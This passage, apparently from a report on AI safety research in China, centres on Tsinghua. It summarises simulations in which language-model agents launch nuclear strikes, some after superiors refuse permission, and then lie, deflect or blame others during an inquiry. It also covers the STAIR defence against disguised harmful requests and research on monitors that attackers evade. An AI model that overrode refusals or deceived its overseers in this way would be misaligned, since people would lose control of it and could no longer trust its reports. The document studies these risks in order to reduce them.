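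Developers usually want a model to be helpful, harmless and honest. Xu and colleagues suspected that the danger lies in situations where a model cannot be all three, so they built four of them. Two are wars in which the catastrophic act is a nuclear strike, and two are set in laboratories, where it is something like editing human genes. In one situation of each kind, the agent stands to gain something by acting, and in the other it wants to prevent a loss.

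Each round, the agent chooses from a limited set of actions, one of which is catastrophic. A second language model simulates the rest of the world and reports events that steadily increase the pressure. The agent has full authority to act, but its instructions encourage it to ask permission before the catastrophic step. Its superiors always refuse. The simulation ends when the agent takes that step or when the rounds run out. In a second stage, an agent that acted without asking faces an inquiry, with bad consequences if it is found responsible. It can admit what it did, deny it, give a vague answer or blame someone else, and the researchers count the last three as deception.

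In all, the team ran 14,400 simulations on 12 models, but split them among many combinations of model and scenario. A rate of 50 per cent measured on 100 runs, for example, could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

Most of the models took the catastrophic step in 13 to 99 per cent of runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, never launched a strike in the war scenarios. Models that took the step asked permission first in 0 to 80 per cent of cases. About 72 per cent of the catastrophic decisions came within ten rounds. In the war scenarios, agents were more dangerous when trying to avoid a loss than when hoping for a gain.

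Among ordinary models, those that reasoned better took the catastrophic step less often. But models trained to reason at length before answering, like OpenAI's o1, took it unusually often. Xu and colleagues see this as a warning about more capable systems. With only 12 models, though, it's hard to separate the effect of reasoning from other differences in how companies train their models.

The researchers also took away the agent's authority to decide. Some agents still launched the strike after a superior had explicitly refused permission, which is more worrying than a bad decision by an agent that was free to decide. In another variation, adding the sentence "You should never forget your task" made deception 1.4 to 4.6 times as common.

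Xu and colleagues report an "overall deception rate" of 91.3 per cent, which probably means that agents lied at least once in 42 of 46 combinations of model and scenario. There were 48 combinations, but the 46 exclude two in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet never acted. This is still a poor result, but much less dramatic than agents lying in 91.3 per cent of runs. The figure can't mean that, because the average rates were 20 and 40 per cent in the two war scenarios and 41 and 54 per cent in the two laboratory scenarios.

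The set-up also pushes the rates upwards. The model has a nuclear strike on its list of options from the start, the pressure only grows, and asking permission never works. Because the model can act in every round, even a 5 per cent chance of launching per round would lead to a launch in 64 per cent of runs lasting 20 rounds. The model may also treat the scenario as fiction, which the researchers can't rule out from its answers alone.

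Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are abstract and do not offer them as a forecast of real wars. They treat the real-world risk as the product of several probabilities, including the chance that people give an AI such power, and the simulations address only what an agent does once it has that power. They advise keeping agents disconnected from dangerous systems, since written instructions did not reliably stop the agents.

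The models Xu and colleagues tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may be more cautious. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested eight frontier models on scenarios written by experts and found that they nearly always avoided using nuclear weapons, though they chose nuclear threats far more often. The country a model acted for affected its answers more than sentences urging a strike did, and answers often changed from run to run. These results don't refute Xu and colleagues, because both the scenarios and the models differ, but they suggest that the 2025 rates don't describe language models in general.

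A student who works on a project like this learns to turn a vague fear into a scenario with outcomes that can be counted, run it thousands of times and work out how much of the result comes from the scenario's design. Regulators would need people with these skills to test whether AI systems cross the red lines on deception and power seeking. However, this work is experimental, and Yao has called for theory.

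### STAIR

Dong's best-known recent contribution to alignment is *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method that trains models to reason about the risks of a request before deciding whether to answer. Companies usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it many examples of refusals, and the model learns to start its answer with an apology. If an attacker disguises a request well enough to get past those first words, the model often goes on to give a harmful answer.

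They first fine-tuned a model on examples in which reasoning steps precede the answer. The model then wrote many chains of reasoning for each request and scored its own final answers for safety (S) and helpfulness (H), each from −1 to 1. The researchers combined the scores into a single reward, R = S × H + 2S, used it to work out which reasoning steps led to better answers, and trained the model to prefer those steps. They did this three times.

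| Answer | S | H | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe refusal that helps nobody | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unsafe and useless | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unsafe and helpful | −1 | 1 | −3 |

A safe answer always gets a higher reward than an unsafe one. The formula equals S × (H + 2), and since H + 2 is never less than 1, the reward is positive exactly when S is. Among unsafe answers, the more useful ones get a lower reward, so clear instructions for making a weapon rank below muddled ones. This is a small proof of the kind Yao likes, but it covers only the reward, so if the model wrongly scores a dangerous answer as safe, the formula will still reward the model for it.

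On a test with two kinds of disguised harmful request, the method raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 0.41 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The score reached 0.94, about the same as Claude 3.5's, when the researchers let the model search through several lines of reasoning before answering. The model also became more helpful, and its answers beat GPT-4's in 39 per cent of comparisons, up from 26 per cent. Safety training often makes a model less useful, which Dong says is the problem he most wanted to solve. The model still failed to refuse about 30 per cent of highly toxic requests from real conversations, and Zhang and colleagues tried the method only on two fairly small models. Dong told DeepTech that the method is also slower than deciding at once whether a request is safe, though this matters less if people use reasoning models anyway.

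DeepTech writes in its introduction to the interview that the Chinese company DeepSeek used STAIR for the safety alignment of its R1 model. That can't be true of the original R1, which Zhang and colleagues included as a comparison. It scored 0.31, the lowest of the commercial models they tested. A later version may have used STAIR.

STAIR also isn't a simple example of training in Yao's institutes. Zhang Yichi, one of its two lead authors, was Zhu Jun's doctoral student in Tsinghua's older Department of Computer Science, and other authors came from companies and Beihang University. The College of AI hired an experienced safety researcher in Dong, but at least part of the doctoral training behind STAIR took place elsewhere in the university.

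### Harmful outputs and loss of control

Much of this research has little to do with the dangers Yao talks about most. STAIR defends against people who try to make a model say something harmful, and Dong's early work concerned noise that makes a network misread a picture. Neither problem involves a model with aims of its own. Researchers could do such work for years without learning how to correct or stop a system that resists, and graduates trained on it might count as safety researchers without having studied loss of control.

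Dong answers that his research has changed with the technology. At an alignment workshop in July 2026, he argued that the main danger is spreading from people who misuse AI to AI that deceives people. He told DeepTech that his group now studies the conditions under which a model would escape control, the abilities it would need, and whether anyone would notice. The group also wants to know whether a model that realises people are watching it will try to get away from them. He sees no sign that any current model has escaped control completely, but thinks early forms of deception are worth studying now because control would be hard to regain once lost.

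This describes a research programme, and one would expect a safety researcher to call his own programme timely. *Nuclear Deployed* is stronger evidence that students in Yao's institutes already do such work, because an agent that launches a strike after its superiors have refused permission is a small, simulated failure of control.

The older research is also more useful than the objection implies. Dong criticises Anthropic for protecting its Fable 5 model with a detector that passes sensitive requests to a weaker model, because the detector stops many harmless questions and some attackers still get round it. A company that uses a detector to watch for misbehaviour by the AI itself would have the same two problems, with the AI as the attacker. Someone who has spent a doctorate breaking detectors is well prepared to test that one, but would still have to learn how to study an attacker that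 can recognise a test and behave well during it.

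## The 2026 safety hub and the wider Chinese field

On 15 July 2026 Tsinghua opened the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽), a centre for the kind of research that Dong Yinpeng, Xu Wei and a few colleagues already do in separate parts of the university. It covers alignment, evaluation, loss-of-control risk and interpretability (working out from a model's internal calculations why it behaves as it does). The hub has a shared workspace, invites visiting scholars and plans to support early-career researchers. Tsinghua reported the launch on 21 July, along with an international academic symposium on AI safety. The details about the hub's work and plans are less certain than the launch itself, because the fullest English account is a machine-generated summary.

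The workspace may matter more than it sounds, because Tsinghua's safety researchers are spread over IIIS, the College of AI and the older computer science department. Finding out whether a model is hiding a skill takes people who can train such a model, interpret its internals and design a fair test, and they often work in different buildings. Visiting scholars would also ease the shortage of supervisors, at least briefly. A visitor who stays for a term can start a student on a problem but can't supervise a whole doctorate.

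The hub's size is unclear because Tsinghua does not appear to have published a director's name, staff numbers, a budget or fellowship terms. No research seems to have come out under the hub's name, though five months is a short time to produce any. The hub's description would fit either a room with 30 desks or a programme that pays for 30 doctorates. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, the programme would need $3 million a year, and the room far less.

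### CnAISDA

The hub belongs to one university, while the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) connects eight institutions. Its leaders present it abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up. Concordia AI sorts the founding members into three groups:

- universities and research institutes: Tsinghua, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
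- state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- government think tanks: the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)

Yao gave the keynote at the association's Paris event on 11 February 2025. According to Zhan Zhao's report for the news site Guangming, he said that AI safety research was flourishing in China and that its research teams kept growing. The report gives no figures. When an audience member asked how developing countries could take part in AI governance, Yao proposed academic exchanges that would send students and scholars from those countries to technologically advanced places. His proposal concerned training in AI generally rather than in AI safety.

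The association's main job is to represent China in international discussions, and it also advises the government, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). It gives foreign institutes one organisation to contact and spares Chinese officials from choosing among rival institutions. It does not test AI models or impose requirements on Chinese companies. At the time of the study it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute began with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

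Singer and colleagues believe the experts behind the association are genuinely worried. They quote Yao comparing advanced AI to a new species at the 2024 World AI Conference and warning that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". They are less sure about the government, which they think backs the association mostly because it wants to take part in global discussions. According to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers, the association's exact relationship with the government is unclear, but an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has publicly confirmed the government's support.

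The association is good at bringing people together. Wang Miao reported for the news site IT Home that it hosted a plenary session at the World AI Conference in July 2025, which Turing laureates Yao, Hinton, Bengio and David Patterson attended. CAICT and other institutions used the occasion to publish a new version of the safety commitments that Chinese AI companies had signed the previous December. DeepSeek had signed the first version but was absent from the second.

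On 18 July 2026, three days after the hub opened, Yao gave the opening remarks at a closed meeting of the association in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. He presented a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. He named three main risks, "misuse, long-horizon loss of control, and cognitive erosion", according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Cognitive erosion probably means that people get worse at thinking for themselves. "Long-horizon" could refer to agents that work for days without supervision or to a danger that is still far off, and the difference would matter to a student choosing a research topic.

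Yao, who had called for basic theory two years earlier, also told the meeting that safety depends on open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations. The other speakers dealt with evaluation too. Xu Wei spoke about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety, presumably a scale for grading how well an organisation manages it. More than 70 people came, including conference delegates from the United States, Britain and India. The association now gives technical evaluation a prominent place, but the work presented came from its members, so the Carnegie analysis still seems broadly right.

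### I-AIIG and policy research

Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a university policy institute, separate from the association. The two are easy to confuse because I-AIIG co-hosts the association's events and publishes news about them. I-AIIG makes recommendations on Chinese AI rules, studies those of other countries and organises international forums. Its dean, Xue Lan, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and also heads Schwarzman College, where about 80 per cent of the students come from outside China.

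In July 2026 the Institute for AI International Governance co-hosted a side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September a session in New York linked to the UN General Assembly. A young researcher there can learn how officials write rules and who has to agree to them without training a model. China will need such people if it wants to enforce red lines, but they are not the technical researchers Yao says the field lacks.

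### Other Chinese centres

Peking University is a founding member of CnAISDA and does much of its safety research in ordinary research groups. Its researchers led *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), a review of methods for making AI systems do what people intend. The university is also a partner in FlagSafe, the Beijing Academy of AI's platform for research on attacking models, defending them and examining their internals, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026).

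Peking University also helped set up the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment, which the Institute of Automation leads. "Superalignment" means aligning systems more capable than the people supervising them. Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* names Liu Chao, a professor at the university, as deputy director. The city presented the laboratory as part of a wider group of institutions working on AI safety governance.

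Elmgren and Guest (2024) explain in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* that Shanghai AI Laboratory, by contrast, exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs. The laboratory has nevertheless produced the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench and a widely used evaluation platform. Its 2025 tests of 18 models used software from the British safety institute. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a new group on AI safety standards that first met in March 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

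| Centre | Who runs it | Main safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Qingzhi AI Safety Hub | Tsinghua | Alignment, evaluation, interpretability, loss-of-control risk |
| Peking University | Its own research groups, often with partners | Alignment; attack, defence and examination of models |
| Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment | Institute of Automation, with Peking and Beijing Normal universities | Safety risks, governance, alignment of highly capable systems |
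| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Benchmarks, tests of frontier risks, safety standards |

A student who wants a job running large tests might do best in Shanghai, where the laboratory already has the software and a risk framework to test against. Tsinghua's advantage is its students, and AI Frontiers also counts the university among the top producers of safety research. However, the hub has yet to show that it adds to what Tsinghua was already doing.

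### How big is the field?

The best available counts are Concordia AI's counts of papers. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found an average of nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, and identified 11 key research groups that had written a substantial share of those papers. The count included work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power seeking, but it didn't cover everything a Chinese university might call *anquan*.

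Concordia AI later counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, a rise of 58 per cent in ten months, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The April figure is nearly four times the 2024 average. Single months can mislead, however, because researchers tend to finish papers shortly before conference deadlines. Some of the rise may also come from researchers giving familiar work on attacks and defences a fashionable new label. Still, random variation alone is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold increase.

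There seems to be no good count of AI safety researchers in China. At 57 papers a month, China would produce 684 a year. If each paper had six authors, about 4,100 people would have taken part if each appeared on one paper, or about 1,400 if each appeared on three. These authorship figures are guesses, and many of these people would be students who write one safety paper and move on. The number who intend to spend their careers on AI safety is probably much smaller, and a few dozen well-supported places at the hub could noticeably increase it.

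### Obstacles to a safety career

The pull of industry is strong at Tsinghua. The Wire China's *Tsinghua's Central Role in China's AI Revolution* (2026) describes the university as one of the main drivers of China's AI talent boom and the source of Zhipu AI and many other start-ups. Graduates who go into industry can still work on safety. The 17 companies that signed the December 2024 commitments promised to put resources into dedicated safety teams, and ByteDance had a new safety department by October 2026, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted.

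But outsiders see little of what such teams do. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine models had results by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The figure makes current practice look somewhat worse than it is, because it includes years when few developers anywhere published such tests and counts minor releases equally with flagships. Companies may also test in private. That protects users if the tests are good, but a young researcher can't build an academic reputation on unpublished results. The hub could let researchers publish, though how well it can compete for graduates depends on pay, which is unknown.

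Firm evidence on study abroad is harder to find, because nobody seems to have tracked where Chinese students interested in safety go. Lyu Kaifeng's return from Princeton is encouraging but only one case. The Wire China reports that several prominent scientists have moved from the United States to China, including the Nobel-winning chemist Omar Yaghi, who joined Tsinghua in July 2026, but a famous chemist's move is weak evidence of what young computer scientists will do. Study abroad also does the field some good, since students may find supervisors there whom they couldn't find at home. Visiting scholars at the hub could provide some of the same teaching to students who stay in China.

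The hub and the association have done less about funding, at least in public, than about the other obstacles. EconoTimes reports that research groups are concentrated at universities, and that broad figures on donations don't show how much reaches independent researchers. A doctoral student at Tsinghua has the university's support, but someone who wants to work outside a university may have nowhere to apply for funding. CnAISDA had no budget of its own when Singer and colleagues studied it, so it could hardly fund fellowships. In the Sinica Podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech*, analysts also discussed how treating AI as a national security issue, in both China and the United States, leaves people who work on trust and safety with fewer resources.

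National security concerns also hinder international exchange. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of AI, one of CnAISDA's founding members, on its Entity List, which stops organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing doesn't forbid ordinary academic contact, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage such contact because the boundaries are unclear. An American researcher might discuss a paper with someone from the academy but hesitate to send them the test code. Singer and colleagues also point to proposed American laws that would restrict joint AI research with China. By July 2026 the two countries were taking tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models, according to DigiChina's *Forum*.

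Contact has continued all the same. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019, and in May 2026 the Chinese and US governments agreed to start an official dialogue. According to Beijing Normal University, Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge launched a research network on AI development and governance in 2025. CnAISDA is most useful for this kind of contact, because foreign institutes that want to meet Chinese safety experts can approach it. Such meetings mainly help senior people. A doctoral student gains more from working alongside a foreign specialist for several months, which the hub's visiting programme could provide if visitors can get permission to come.

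The breadth of *anquan* affects which jobs exist and what they involve. The vice-chairs of Zhou Bowen's standards group come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response team, a police research institute and a centre that tests the security of information technology. A state benchmark for AI models is meant to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (answers a model makes up), according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). In November 2026 Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba agreed to set up a centre for "frontier safety" research. Its first nine projects cover attacks on models and their defence, agents and devices, software security and privacy, according to 钛媒体's *华中科技大学与阿里巴巴联合成立AI前沿安全研究中心*. All of this work is worthwhile, and some of the research on agents may bear on loss of control,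 but loss of control does not appear in any of the four project headings.

A broad term can also help researchers, who may be able to use general security funding to study deceptive models. But when money is short, work on loss of control may be funded last. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Official attention has since grown, and in September 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risk. The hub names loss-of-control risk as one of its four areas, so students who want to work on it there shouldn't have to present their work as something else.
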